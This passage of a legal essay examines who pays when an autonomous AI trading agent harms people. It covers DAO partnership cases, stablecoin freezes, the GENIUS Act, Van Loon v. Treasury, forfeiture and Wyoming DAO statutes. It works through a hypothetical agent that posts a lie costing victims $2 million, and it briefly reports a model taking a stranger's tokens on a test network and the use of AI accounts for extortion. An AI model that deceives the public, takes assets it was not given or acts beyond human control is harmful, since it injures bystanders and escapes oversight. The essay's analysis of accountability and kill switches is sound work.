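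Nobody appears to have announced that the DAO paid the penalty, and it is unclear whether all trading stopped. Taking down a website doesn't remove smart contracts from a blockchain, so anyone who knew how to use them directly could have kept trading unless the token holders voted to suspend the contracts. The judge evidently saw this difficulty, since he remarked that removing the website might be the only way to give his prohibition any effect. In the earlier ruling, he had doubted that the CFTC could make individual holders hand over treasury money, because nobody had suggested that any one of them controlled it alone.

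The only payment the CFTC is known to have secured over bZx is the $250,000 settlement with the company and its two founders, who could be identified and located.

### When token holders become partners

A judgment against a DAO's name is worth little to a victim if the treasury is empty or out of reach. Private plaintiffs have therefore tried to make the members pay by arguing that the DAO is a general partnership, meaning two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners. Each partner is liable for all of the partnership's debts, so a victim can collect the whole sum from any partner who has money. A partnership needs no registration or signed agreement, and under California law people who run a business together in this way are partners even if they never intended to be. The law presumes that someone who receives a share of the profits is a partner, unless the money is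 for something else, such as wages or interest on a loan.

The first important ruling came in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, in which users who had lost money in the bZx theft sued the DAO, its founders and two investment firms that allegedly held governance tokens. They argued that whoever ran the platform had been negligent in letting one phishing email expose so much money. In March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego refused to dismiss the negligence claim. He found it plausible that the DAO was a partnership, since token holders governed the business and could vote to distribute its treasury among themselves. On this view, according to Proskauer, anyone who held the token at the relevant time could be liable for all of the harm.

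*Sarcuni* is the DAO case that most resembles a claim by victims of an agent, because the plaintiffs relied on ordinary negligence and had lost only money. But they were customers who had entrusted their funds to the platform, which gave them an advantage over strangers. The ruling also assumed that their allegations were true, and no published decision appears to have tested them at trial.

*Samuels v. Lido DAO* drew more attention because the defendants were famous. Lido runs software that lets people earn rewards for helping to secure Ethereum without locking up their ether. Andrew Samuels bought its governance token, LDO, on the Gemini exchange and lost money. In December 2023 he sued Lido, claiming it had sold unregistered securities, which can entitle a buyer to a refund without proof of fraud. He also sued four investment firms (Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz, Dragonfly and Robot Ventures),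 arguing that they were Lido's partners.

Samuels served Lido DAO by posting *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint* in its research forum, with permission from the judge, Vince Chhabria. The forum didn't allow links, so readers had to replace "[dot]" with a full stop in the addresses of the court papers. The judge deemed the DAO served as of 27 June 2024.

Lido DAO never formally appeared in the case. However, its token holders voted to appoint an entity to respond to the lawsuit, and a company called Dolphin CL argued that the DAO was mere software and could not be a defendant, according to Midpage's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024). The vote may have weakened that argument because it suggested that the DAO was a group of people able to make decisions together.

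In November 2024 Judge Chhabria allowed the claims against Lido DAO and three of the four investors to proceed. He applied the California definition of a partnership, as Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* describes, and found that Samuels had adequately alleged one. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025), Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly stayed in the case because Samuels had plausibly alleged that they took a meaningful part in governing and managing Lido. The judge dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures because investing in the project was not enough to make it a partner, and Samuels had not alleged that it took part in governance or had ever said it would.

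No court appears to have decided yet whether Lido is a partnership, so the headline of The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions* goes too far. Samuels had only to allege that a partnership existed, as DL News reported. Judge Chhabria left the exact terms and membership of any partnership to a later stage, when both sides would have evidence, according to Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles*. The next reported ruling, in September 2025, concerned only whether a private arbitrator should hear the case instead. The court refused because the request for arbitration came too late, according to *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (Donoho, 2025).

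The case over Compound, a platform for lending and borrowing crypto, is older and no further along on this point. In *Houghton v. Leshner*, three plaintiffs sued the DAO, its founders and several investors, again over unregistered securities. The plaintiffs had held less than $100 worth of Compound's COMP token, according to The Block's *Compound DAO sued by plaintiffs who held only $100 in COMP tokens* (2022). They filed the suit the day after the Ooki hearing, and it went to the same judge. Two of the defendants, Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, were trying at the time to persuade him that a DAO could not be sued.

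Blockworks' *Securities lawsuit against Compound founders, investors to proceed* reports the plaintiffs' allegation that fewer than ten people controlled over half of the voting power in Compound's DAO. The judge let the case proceed in 2023. If the plaintiffs can prove that allegation, it undermines the idea that a DAO has no leaders and gives them a short list of people to pursue.

Andreessen Horowitz waited twenty months before asking to move the dispute to arbitration. It relied on Coinbase's customer terms because the plaintiffs had bought their tokens on that exchange. The Ninth Circuit refused in October 2025 in *Houghton v. Polychain Alchemy, LLC*, holding that Andreessen Horowitz had waited too long and that the terms bound only Coinbase and its customers anyway. The decision isn't binding precedent, but it would help people who bought a token on an exchange after an agent had lied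 about it, because the agent's backers would have difficulty using the exchange's terms to keep the case out of court.

The appeals court did not consider whether Compound was a partnership. Under a 2024 schedule published by Mondaq, the judge was to hear arguments on the evidence in February 2026, but no published ruling on the partnership question appears to have followed. According to court records on PacerMonitor, the plaintiffs were still trying to serve the DAO itself almost two years into the case.

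### Who was named and who paid

The SEC and the CFTC have also settled several cases that involved DAOs or governance tokens.

| Case | Whom the agency named | What they agreed to pay |
|---|---|---|
| DeFi Money Market (SEC, 2021) | Two founders and their company | $12.8 million in proceeds, plus a $125,000 penalty from each founder |
| BarnBridge (SEC, 2023) | The DAO and its two founders | Nearly $1.5 million from the DAO and $125,000 from each founder |
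| Uniswap (CFTC, 2024) | The company that developed the platform | $175,000 |
| Mango Markets (SEC, 2024) | The DAO, a foundation and a company | Nearly $700,000 between them |

No ordinary token holder had to pay a penalty in any of these cases. BarnBridge and Mango show that a DAO can pay if its members want it to, since in both cases the token holders voted to resolve the matter with the regulator. Those DAOs had founders or affiliated companies that the SEC could pursue anyway, so refusing to cooperate would have achieved little. (The SEC's dispute with American CryptoFed, a DAO registered as a company in Wyoming, was about registering tokens and produced no comparable payment.)

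Private lawsuits may matter more from now on. Donoho notes that the current US administration has made cases about crypto sales a lower priority, while investors filed dozens of new class actions in 2025. Private plaintiffs have a stronger incentive than regulators to find a member with money, because they want compensation and their lawyers usually want a share of it.

### The small voter's objection

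Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, said after the Lido ruling that any participation in a DAO, "even posting in a forum", could make someone liable for what other members do. His firm was a defendant, but the worry is reasonable. If a DAO owes $2 million and has $400,000 in its treasury, splitting the shortfall in proportion to holdings would leave a member with 0.1% of the tokens owing $1,600. As a general partner, that member could have to pay all $1.6 million and then try to recover the rest from the others, who may be anonymous. This would penalise openness, because members who voted under their real names would be most at risk.

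*Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, raises a related concern, that someone who buys tokens later might take on liabilities from before they joined. California's partnership statute largely addresses this, because a new partner isn't personally liable for debts the partnership incurred earlier, although their stake in it may shrink to pay them. The statute also gives existing partners some protection. A judgment against the partnership is not a judgment against each partner, so a victim has to sue the partners they want to collect from, and normally has to exhaust the partnership's assets before collecting from them.

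The rulings also set some limits, but they differ on who counts as a member. The CFTC defined Ooki DAO as the token holders who had voted. The judge thought that holders who never voted seemed to belong too, because the only apparent reason to hold the token was to be able to vote. *Sarcuni* similarly points to everyone who held tokens at the relevant time. Under the Lido ruling, an investor counted as a member only if it had taken a meaningful part in running the business or had at least said it would.

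The Lido approach is the most convincing for personal liability. The judge in the Ooki case was deciding whether the group could be sued at all, and including inactive holders in its definition cost them nothing because the CFTC wanted no money from them individually. Making someone pay all of a business's debts needs a stronger reason. Co-owners of a business ordinarily have some real say in it, but the SEC's report on The DAO explains why a small token holder may have none.

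Defendants will have another good argument if one of these cases reaches trial. Nobody can join a partnership without the consent of all the existing partners, unless the partners agree otherwise, and a DAO's members don't know who is buying its tokens. Plaintiffs could answer that people who issue a freely tradable token have consented in advance to whoever buys it. No court appears to have settled the point after hearing evidence.

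So far, plaintiffs have mostly sued founders and investment firms, since identifying and suing someone with $50 of tokens would cost more than it could recover. This makes small voters less likely to be sued but gives them no legal protection, and a wealthy person with a small holding can't rely on it. A DAO can protect its members more reliably by registering as a company with limited liability, which several American states now allow.

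### How far the analogy reaches

Suppose the developer of the trading agent that cost 500 people $2 million had sold tokens that entitled their holders to vote on the agent's strategy and share its profits. The holders would closely resemble the alleged partners in Lido. If three investment funds had voted to let the agent post on X without human review, the victims would have identifiable defendants who could probably afford the $1.6 million that the wallet couldn't cover. They would also have good evidence, because a DAO's votes are usually public and its members often argue in public forums. A court could see who had warned about false posts and who had voted to skip human review anyway.

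Partnership law would make the members answer only for wrongs the partnership had committed. In the Ooki, Lido and Compound cases, the claimants relied on statutes that require registration, so they didn't have to prove anyone had been careless. The 500 victims would have to rely mainly on negligence, as the plaintiffs in *Sarcuni* did, and they would face the same doubt about financial loss as in a claim against the developer alone.

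The victims might also struggle to sue as a group, and an average loss of $4,000 may be too small to justify suing alone. Donoho describes two decisions in 2025 in which courts allowed buyers to bring class actions over unregistered securities but not over consumer-protection claims, which tend to depend on each buyer's circumstances. A claim that each victim bought because of the agent's post also depends on those circumstances.

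Holding a token connected with an agent doesn't always make someone a partner. Somebody who bought the Lobstar Wilde token for fun had no apparent say in the agent's business and no claim on its income.

If one person launches an agent alone, there is no partnership, because a partnership needs at least two persons and software isn't one. The agent doesn't shield the developer from liability, but the victims have no richer partner to sue. If a friend had put up half the money in return for half the profits and a say in how the agent traded, the two might be partners even if they had never used the word. An agent's funding and profits are therefore worth tracing even after the deployer has been found.

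The judge in the Ooki case rejected the argument that the DAO was only a technology, because people were using the administrator keys. A court could not give that reason for an agent with no operator, whose keys nobody can use. Service would fail for a similar reason. Papers posted in Ooki's forum reached people who discussed them and held a vote, but papers sent to an agent's chat window might reach only a language model. Even if the agent replied, it could not be a party to the case, and a default judgment against it would bind nobody.

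The victims could still try to hold the people who used to be in control liable. If the token holders had voted to destroy the keys a year before the harm, a court could ask whether that group decision was careless, as it could if a single developer had destroyed them. Partners don't escape a partnership's existing liabilities by dissolving it. The former members would reply that there was no liability when they voted, because nobody had lost anything yet, and that the partnership no longer existed by the time somebody did. None of the DAO cases resolves this question, because in each the members were allegedly still in control.

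## Freezing the money and stopping the agent

If the 500 victims of the hypothetical trading agent win their lawsuit against its developer, someone still has to move the cryptocurrency by signing a transaction from the agent's wallet or using some other technical power over the tokens in it. The victims also need to act quickly, because the agent can keep spending money and doing harm during the case. Courts give orders to people and companies, so what the victims get depends on who can still move or freeze the money or stop the agent.

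### Owning money and being able to move it

Legal title to an asset is a right that courts will enforce, while control of a private key is the practical ability to move the asset. The difference rarely matters for a bank account, because a creditor who has won a judgment can have an officer serve papers on the bank, which then pays from the debtor's account. When the owner of a wallet holds the key, no third party can make that payment. The judge has to order the owner to send the money or hand over the key, and can fine or jail them for contempt of court if they refuse.

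Even a long jail term for contempt can fail to recover the money. H. Beatty Chadwick, a Pennsylvania lawyer, spent 14 years in jail for not handing over $2.5 million in a divorce case. He said he had lost it in bad investments, and in 2009 a judge released him although he had never handed it over. Courts aren't supposed to jail people for disobeying an order they can't comply with, so a developer who had sealed the wallet's key in hardware would have a defence if the judge believed they couldn't retrieve it.

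A court can't compel the agent itself. A judge can order the developer to tell the agent to pay, but only if the developer can still instruct it.

Court orders work well against people who keep some technical power over the money. In February 2023 the High Court in London ordered the team behind Oasis.app, a website for managing crypto loans, to help recover assets from the theft of about $320 million from Wormhole, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. The thief had put some of the proceeds into smart contracts that the team could still change, which let the team help move collateral worth about $225 million out of the thief's reach without the thief's key.

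### Who owns an agent's money

No court appears to have decided who owns money that an agent has earned. The simplest answer is that it belongs to the deployer, just as the coins in a vending machine belong to the machine's owner. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, takes roughly this approach. It would prevent AI systems from owning anything, including digital assets, and attribute their assets to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating them. That wording doesn't settle who gets the money if different people did those things.

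Other people may own part of the wallet's contents. If an agent takes tokens from a stranger's wallet, as OpenAI's model did on a test network, the stranger normally still owns them and can claim them ahead of the deployer's creditors. People an agent tricked into paying it may also be able to cancel the deal and claim the money. The 500 victims are in a weaker position because they bought their tokens from other holders, so the agent's wallet doesn't contain their money. They are ordinary creditors of whoever is liable to them.

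People who dealt honestly with the agent have some protection too. Most American states have adopted Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial transactions. It generally lets someone keep cryptocurrency if they gave value for it in good faith, got control of it and had no notice of a competing claim. A hosting company that the agent had paid could usually keep the payment.

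A developer might argue that they gave up the money in the wallet when they gave up the key. If so, victims who sued the developer couldn't collect from the wallet, since creditors can take only what their debtor owns. The victims would answer that a person can give up the key and still own the money. They could also rely on state laws that let creditors undo a transfer that a debtor made to avoid paying them, or made for nothing while insolvent.

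### Companies that can still act

Courts can't realistically order a public blockchain to stop. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, and that blockchains are designed to stay available even if some of the people running them are hostile. Victims and regulators therefore turn to the companies around the blockchain.

| Who can act | What usually makes them act | Speed | What they can't reach |
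|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | A court order or seizure warrant that names the address; sometimes a police request | Minutes once the issuer decides, but an order can take months | Ether and other issuers' tokens |
| Exchange | A freezing order, a warrant or a police request | Often the same day in an emergency | Money outside its customers' accounts |
| Custodial wallet company | The same | Often the same day | Wallets whose keys it doesn't hold |
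| Hosting or model company | Its own terms of service, or a court order | Minutes to close an account | The wallet, and agents that run elsewhere |
| Domain registrar or registry | A seizure warrant or court order | Usually days | Smart contracts, wallets and social media accounts |

To freeze a stablecoin, the issuer uses a single transaction to add the wallet's address to a list in the token's smart contract, which then blocks transfers from that address. A private victim can get a freeze without knowing whom to sue, as LCX, an exchange in Liechtenstein, did in 2022. In January a thief took almost $8 million from LCX, which traced some of the money to a wallet that held USDC, a stablecoin from the company Circle, and sued unnamed defendants in New York. In June, nearly five months after the theft, a judge ordered about $1.3 million frozen and let LCX's lawyers serve the papers by sending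 the wallet a token that contained a link to them.

Exchanges can often name an account holder as well as freeze the money. In 2019 an English insurer paid hackers 109.25 bitcoins, worth about $950,000, to unlock a Canadian client's computers. Investigators traced 96 of them to an account at the exchange Bitfinex. The High Court in London held that bitcoins are property, froze those 96 and ordered Bitfinex to disclose what it knew about the account holder.

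An exchange account is the most familiar kind of custodial wallet, and the exchange may act without a court order. In April 2022, Binance recovered $5.8 million from 86 accounts that had received some of the funds stolen by North Korean hackers. Services that hold keys for agents are newer. A court could order one to refuse to sign transactions, but no published case appears to involve such an order.

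A hosting company may hold a copy of the agent's private key as well as its program, perhaps in a forgotten backup. Investigators who find the key could use it to seize the agent's money. In early 2022 American investigators used a warrant to search the cloud storage of Ilya Lichtenstein, who later admitted hacking Bitfinex. They found a file of private keys and used them to seize about 94,000 bitcoins, then worth $3.6 billion.

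Companies that supply AI models usually act under their own terms of service. In August 2025 Anthropic said it had banned accounts used in a scheme to extort at least 17 organisations, with ransom demands that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Closing an account can stop an agent that depends on that company's model, but it doesn't return money to victims. Seizing a domain, like the order to remove Ooki DAO's website, keeps new victims away but doesn't freeze or recover the money. In November 2022 prosecutors in Virginia announced that they had seized seven domains that scammers had used to take over $10 million from five people.

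These companies have usually done nothing wrong, so a judge needs a legal basis for giving them orders. In the United States, an injunction binds the defendant and anyone who knowingly helps the defendant disobey it. The All Writs Act also lets federal courts require outsiders to give reasonable help. In 1977, the Supreme Court relied on it to make a telephone company assist with surveillance.

### Freezing money before a judgment

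A freeze is most useful early, but American federal courts are reluctant to grant one to a plaintiff who only wants damages. In *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that a judge couldn't stop a company from disposing of unrelated assets just because a creditor might later win. Plaintiffs have a better chance of getting a freeze if they claim the particular money in the wallet, as LCX could because it was trying to recover its own stolen funds.

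The 500 victims probably couldn't get the money frozen, since their main claim is negligence and the wallet doesn't contain what they paid. Some states let creditors attach a defendant's assets before judgment, often under strict conditions. English courts are more generous to claimants and can freeze a defendant's general assets if the claimant has a good arguable case and there is a real risk that the defendant will put the assets out of reach.

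Regulators and prosecutors have wider powers, so the victims' best first step may be to report the wallet to them rather than sue. The victims would lose some control over what happens to the money, but they would be much more likely to find it still there.

### What the GENIUS Act requires of issuers

Until recently, American law did not specifically require stablecoins to have a freeze function. The GENIUS Act, passed in July 2025 and due to take effect on 18 January 2027, allows a permitted issuer to issue payment stablecoins only if it can and will comply with any "lawful order". The Act defines this as a final and valid order under federal law, from a court or an authorised federal agency, that requires the issuer to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of its stablecoins. The order must identify the tokens or accounts "with reasonable particularity" and be open to review or appeal.

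This definition suits prosecutors better than private victims. It is unclear whether a temporary freeze, the emergency order a victim needs most, counts as "final", or whether a state court's order in a negligence case counts as one issued under federal law. An issuer still has to obey any court that has power over it, so a victim could succeed without relying on this part of the act.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and will supervise many stablecoin issuers, issued the main rule implementing the GENIUS Act in October 2026. The rule covers reserves, redemption, custody and risk management. According to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026), it leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule.

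FinCEN and OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, proposed that separate rule in April 2026 and took comments until 9 June. They appear not to have issued a final version by early December. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) reports that the final rule would take effect 12 months after it is issued, so the act's duty to obey lawful orders will probably apply for some time before the detailed rule does.

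The proposal matters for agents because it covers wallets that don't belong to the issuer's customers. FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026) explains that issuers have a small number of large, mostly institutional customers, while most illicit activity happens when other people trade the tokens among themselves. An agent's wallet would normally be one of these non-customer wallets. Issuers would need to be able to freeze its tokens, but wouldn't have to decide for themselves whether its transactions were illegal.

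The typical order FinCEN has in mind is a seizure warrant. Federal courts also regularly order issuers to destroy ("burn") frozen tokens and create the same number in a government wallet. This allows the government to recover frozen money even when nobody can use the agent's key. FinCEN says law enforcement has seized hundreds of millions of dollars in stablecoins with such orders, and cites cases of $61 million and nearly $9 million.

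The issuer may not know who deployed the agent. Under the proposal, it would have to check identities and report suspicious activity only when it dealt directly with a customer. The act also calls for foreign issuers to be able to obey lawful orders, but Sullivan & Cromwell note that the proposed rule doesn't cover them. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, is based in El Salvador. It has often frozen tokens at the request of American authorities, so it has the technical ability, but the proposed rule wouldn't require it to do so.

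### Van Loon v. Treasury

Sanctions can cut off money faster than a lawsuit because the government doesn't have to go to court first. In August 2022 OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, after North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds. The listing, which OFAC replaced with a broader one that November, included at least twenty smart contracts that nobody could change.

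Six users who wanted privacy for lawful reasons sued the Treasury. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort and worried that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. A federal judge in Texas ruled for the Treasury, and the users appealed.

On 26 November 2024, three judges of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024). The Treasury had relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block "any property" in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. Willett, writing for the court, reasoned that property must be something that can be owned, and that ownership requires at least some control, including the right to keep other people out.

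Nobody had that control over the pools, the contracts that mixed users' money. In 2020 more than 1,100 people took part in a ceremony that irreversibly removed the developers' power to change them. Anyone could still use the pools after the sanctions, including the North Koreans whom OFAC wanted to stop.

OFAC replied that its regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". Willett held that the pools weren't contracts, because a contract needs at least two parties and the other side was only software. The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which offers snacks to anyone with coins. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can restock, move or unplug it, but nobody could unplug the pools. He held that they weren't services either, because a service involves human effort and the code was only a tool.

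Willett also rejected an argument based on profit. Some holders of Tornado Cash's governance token earned fees, but the fees came from a separate, optional contract that people could still change. Developers could disconnect such a contract, so he distinguished it from the pools. He did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the Treasury could sanction, and said that updating the 1977 act to cover software like this was up to Congress.

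On 18 March 2025 the Treasury asked the district court to limit the judgment to the unchangeable contracts, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group. Three days later it took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list altogether. WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025) quotes the Treasury's explanation that the case raised "novel legal and policy issues". One of the founders, Roman Semenov, stayed on the list.

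The Treasury said it had delisted Tornado Cash at its own discretion, and did not concede that the Fifth Circuit's ruling had forced it to. Mondaq's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* explains that the users suspected the Treasury of trying to avoid a final judgment so that it could impose the sanctions again. Keely (2025) reports in *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions* that in April the district judge ruled the sanctions unlawful and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing them.

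### What the ruling means for an agent nobody controls

*Van Loon* applies most directly to smart contracts that an agent publishes. If an agent launched a pyramid scheme as an unchangeable contract, the Treasury would have trouble sanctioning it in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Marino and Juels call for research into kill switches for contracts that agents publish. A kill switch would help with sanctioning a contract as well as stopping it, because a person who could turn the contract off would look much more like its owner.

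The comparison is weaker for the agent itself, which usually runs on particular computers rather than on every node of a blockchain. The owners of those computers can unplug them. Sealed hardware stops an owner from reading the key, but not from cutting the power. A court that wants to stop the agent therefore has to find the machines. One order may be enough if the agent uses a single hosting company, but many may be needed if copies are running in several countries.

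The comparison is weakest for the money. People own, sell and inherit ether every day, so it can clearly be owned. Sealing the key shouldn't change that, any more than losing the key to a safe makes its contents impossible to own. A defendant could still argue, under Willett's reasoning, that the ether belongs to nobody because no person can move it or keep others out. That argument is even harder to make for stablecoins, because FinCEN and OFAC take the view that an issuer controls its tokens through its smart contract, wherever they are.

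Even so, sanctions won't often be the right tool. The 1977 act requires a foreign interest in the property, and an agent's wallet may have an American owner or one nobody can identify. Sanctions also only block money, without awarding it to victims.

After the ruling, Money Laundering News' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (2024) observed that the authorities could still pursue people, because people are "invariably" involved in a technology. That was true of Tornado Cash, and prosecutors pursued Roman Storm. If an agent has no operator, the only people involved may be those who launched it, and they may have committed no crime.

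### Suing the money itself

Civil forfeiture is a lawsuit that a government brings against property. It doesn't need a human defendant, so it looks well suited to an agent's wallet. In US federal cases, investigators first persuade a judge that they have probable cause to seize the property. The government then notifies anyone it knows to have an interest and publishes a notice for everybody else. If someone files a claim, the government must prove that the property is more likely than not connected to a crime, and innocent owners can get their share back. If nobody files a claim, the government can win by default.

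In June 2025, American prosecutors filed a forfeiture case against about $225.3 million in USDT that they linked to investment scams with more than 400 suspected victims. The prosecutors didn't have to convict the scammers first. Tether helped by freezing the tokens, burning them and issuing new ones to the government.

An agent's wallet can be hard to forfeit because there must have been a crime. The usual basis would be wire fraud, which requires an intent to defraud. If the trading agent invented its false post without its developer's knowledge, there may have been no criminal fraud and so nothing to forfeit. The government's case would be much stronger if a person had deliberately fed the agent the lie to profit from the price rise. Forfeiture will therefore usually require a human wrongdoer, even an unidentified one, though that person need not be a defendant.

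The government also has to get hold of the property. Issuers can reissue stablecoins, but seizing ether or bitcoin requires the private key. In November 2020 the United States seized 69,370 bitcoins, then worth about $1 billion, that a hacker had stolen from the online drug market Silk Road. It was able to seize them because investigators had identified the hacker, who agreed to hand over the coins.

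Private victims can't bring a civil forfeiture case, and forfeited money goes to the government. Victims who lost money because of the crime can ask the Justice Department for a share, a process called remission. The department often pays these claims but doesn't have to.

### What the 500 victims could collect

If the issuer freezes the trading agent's stablecoins before the agent spends any, the victims can recover at most $250,000 from the freeze, or 12.5% of their losses. If lawyers took a third of that, the victims would receive an average of about $333 each, before deducting the cost of tracing the money.

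If a freeze is delayed, the agent could easily spend the money first. An agent that spent $2,000 a day in stablecoins would use up $250,000 in 125 days, and LCX waited longer than that for its order. An early freeze might also slow the agent down, because the agent couldn't use those tokens to pay for computing.

Recovering the wallet's other $150,000, which is in ether, depends on finding someone who can sign. If the developer has the key, a judge can order them to use it. If a copy is on a rented server, investigators may be able to get it with a warrant. If the only copy is in sealed hardware that nobody can instruct, the ether will remain publicly visible at the agent's address, but the victims will have no way to collect it.

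### Objections to relying on intermediaries

A freeze can affect the wrong person or be based on weak evidence. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York froze about $57.6 million in USDC in a lawsuit by investors over LIBRA, a token that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had promoted. She lifted the freeze in August, nearly three months later, because the defendants had made no attempt to move the money and she doubted that the investors would win.

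The main reply is that a freeze is much easier to reverse than a crypto payment. Federal judges can also make whoever requests a freeze put up money to cover the damage if the freeze turns out to be wrongful. WilmerHale's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act's Requirements* (2026) points to the requirement that orders to issuers identify the tokens or wallet with "reasonable particularity", so issuers don't have to act on an order that is too vague. These safeguards work less well when a business needs the frozen money to pay its staff that week.

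Freezes also raise a due process objection, because people shouldn't lose the use of their money before anyone has heard their side. Courts allow such freezes in emergencies but limit how long they can last. A federal restraining order issued without notice normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. The objection is much stronger when a company freezes tokens because the police asked, since no judge has looked at the evidence and the owner may have to sue a foreign company to get an explanation. Making voluntary freezes expire unless a court confirms them within a few weeks would keep most of the speed and remove much of the unfairness.

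Privacy is harder to protect. Freezing one named address doesn't require anyone to watch the others, and FinCEN decided against making issuers report suspicious transfers between strangers, partly because issuers would have had to monitor transfers around the world. But issuers can be liable for dealing with a sanctioned person even if they had no reason to know the person was sanctioned. Sullivan & Cromwell warn that the proposed rule could be read to mean that issuers should screen everyone who trades their tokens, and doubt that issuers could identify who is behind many of the addresses. An issuer worried about penalties might monitor far more than a court would order, and most of the people it watched would have nothing to do with a harmful agent.

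## Registering a legal entity before launch: DAO company statutes

The 500 victims would face fewer obstacles if the trading agent's developer had set up a company to own it before launch. They would know whom to sue and where to send the court papers, and the company would clearly own the money in the wallet. However, they could usually collect only from the company, not from the people behind it. Since 2018, several American states and the Marshall Islands have passed laws that let DAOs register on roughly these terms, and a developer could use some of them for an agent. But most of these laws don't require a named human, and none of those compared below requires the entity to have any money.

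### What a company gives victims and what it takes away

A company is a legal person, so it can own a wallet and be sued. American states require companies to have a registered agent, a person or firm with an address in the state that accepts legal papers for the company. Victims can serve the papers on that agent, whereas the CFTC needed a judge's permission to serve Ooki DAO by posting them in a chat box. If nobody defends the case, the default judgment binds a company that owns property.

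Registration would most immediately help the 500 victims collect the $250,000 in stablecoins. With a judgment against the wallet's owner, they could ask a court to order the issuer to freeze the tokens and reissue them, and nobody could object that the developer had given up the money. The $150,000 in ether would be as hard to collect as before.

The drawback for victims is limited liability, the rule that members don't have to pay a company's debts from their own assets. Suppose again that three investment funds had voted to let the agent post on X without human review. If the DAO was unregistered and a court treated it as a partnership, the funds might have to cover the missing $1.6 million. If it was a limited liability company (LLC), membership alone would not make them liable. The victims would have to prove that the funds themselves had done something wrong, and no court appears to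 have decided whether voting for a careless proposal is enough.

Registration mostly protects those who invested or voted. The developer gets less protection, because people remain liable for their own wrongs even when they act for a company. Victims could still argue that the developer was careless in launching the agent with no spending cap.

Courts can also make owners who abuse the company form pay its debts, which lawyers call piercing the veil. In *GreenHunter Energy v. Western Ecosystems Technology* (2014), the Wyoming Supreme Court made a parent company pay about $44,000 that its LLC owed a consultant. The parent had underfunded the LLC and chosen which of its bills to pay. Wyoming's LLC statute now limits courts to four factors: fraud, inadequate capital, neglect of required formalities, and mixing the company's money and business with the owner's. Only fraud is enough by itself.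 A developer who treated the agent's wallet as a personal account would run some risk of personal liability, but a court couldn't pierce the veil just because the wallet was too small to pay victims.

Limited liability is harder on strangers than on lenders, because a bank that lends to a thinly funded company can ask the owners for a personal guarantee, while someone who loses money because of a false post had no chance to ask for one. In 1991 the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders should pay for a corporation's torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) in proportion to their shares. Under this rule, a DAO's small token holders would owe only small sums. American law has not adopted the proposal.

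Wyoming's lawmakers chose full protection to spare DAO members the personal liability of partners, as the law firm Frost Brown Todd explains. Later rulings on bZx and Lido showed that members did face this risk.

### Wyoming's statute as passed in 2021

The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* (2021) took effect on 1 July 2021. Under the act, a DAO is an LLC rather than a new kind of entity. Its founding document, the articles of organization, must declare that it is a DAO, and ordinary LLC law covers anything the act doesn't. A DAO needs only one member, and the person who files the papers doesn't have to be a member.

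The company must keep a registered agent in Wyoming. Its articles must include a public identifier, such as a blockchain address, for every smart contract it uses directly to run itself. These identifiers could help victims a great deal, because they link the company's name to addresses that victims can look up on the ledger. They might not lead victims to an agent's wallet, though, since an ordinary wallet isn't a smart contract. The company must amend its articles whenever it changes those contracts, which Frost Brown Todd thought could be onerous for projects that update their code often.

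The 2021 act let a company be run by its members or be "algorithmically managed", with management placed in the smart contract itself. An algorithmically managed company still needed at least one member, but that member didn't have to manage anything. The act allowed algorithmic management only if the smart contracts could be updated.

If the articles conflict with a smart contract, the smart contract generally prevails. Suppose the articles require a person to approve every payment above $10,000, but the treasury contract lets the agent spend without limit. The treasury contract would govern among the members, so the approval requirement in the public filing might provide no protection.

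Members also owe no fiduciary duties (duties of loyalty and care to the company and each other) unless the company's documents impose them. They only have to deal with each other fairly and in good faith. Outsiders can lose out as a result, even though fiduciary duties never protect them directly. If members ruin a company by mismanaging it, a court-appointed receiver can sometimes sue them on the company's behalf and use the money to pay its creditors, but there may be no claim to bring if the members owed no fiduciary duties.

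### The 2022 amendments and human control

Wyoming soon stopped letting code alone manage a DAO company. Since March 2022, under the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022), the members manage the company, either by themselves or together with the smart contracts. The articles must explain how far management is algorithmic. Every smart contract a DAO uses must be open to updates, whoever manages the company. If the articles leave out the public identifier, the company has 30 days to supply it before the secretary of state must dissolve the company.

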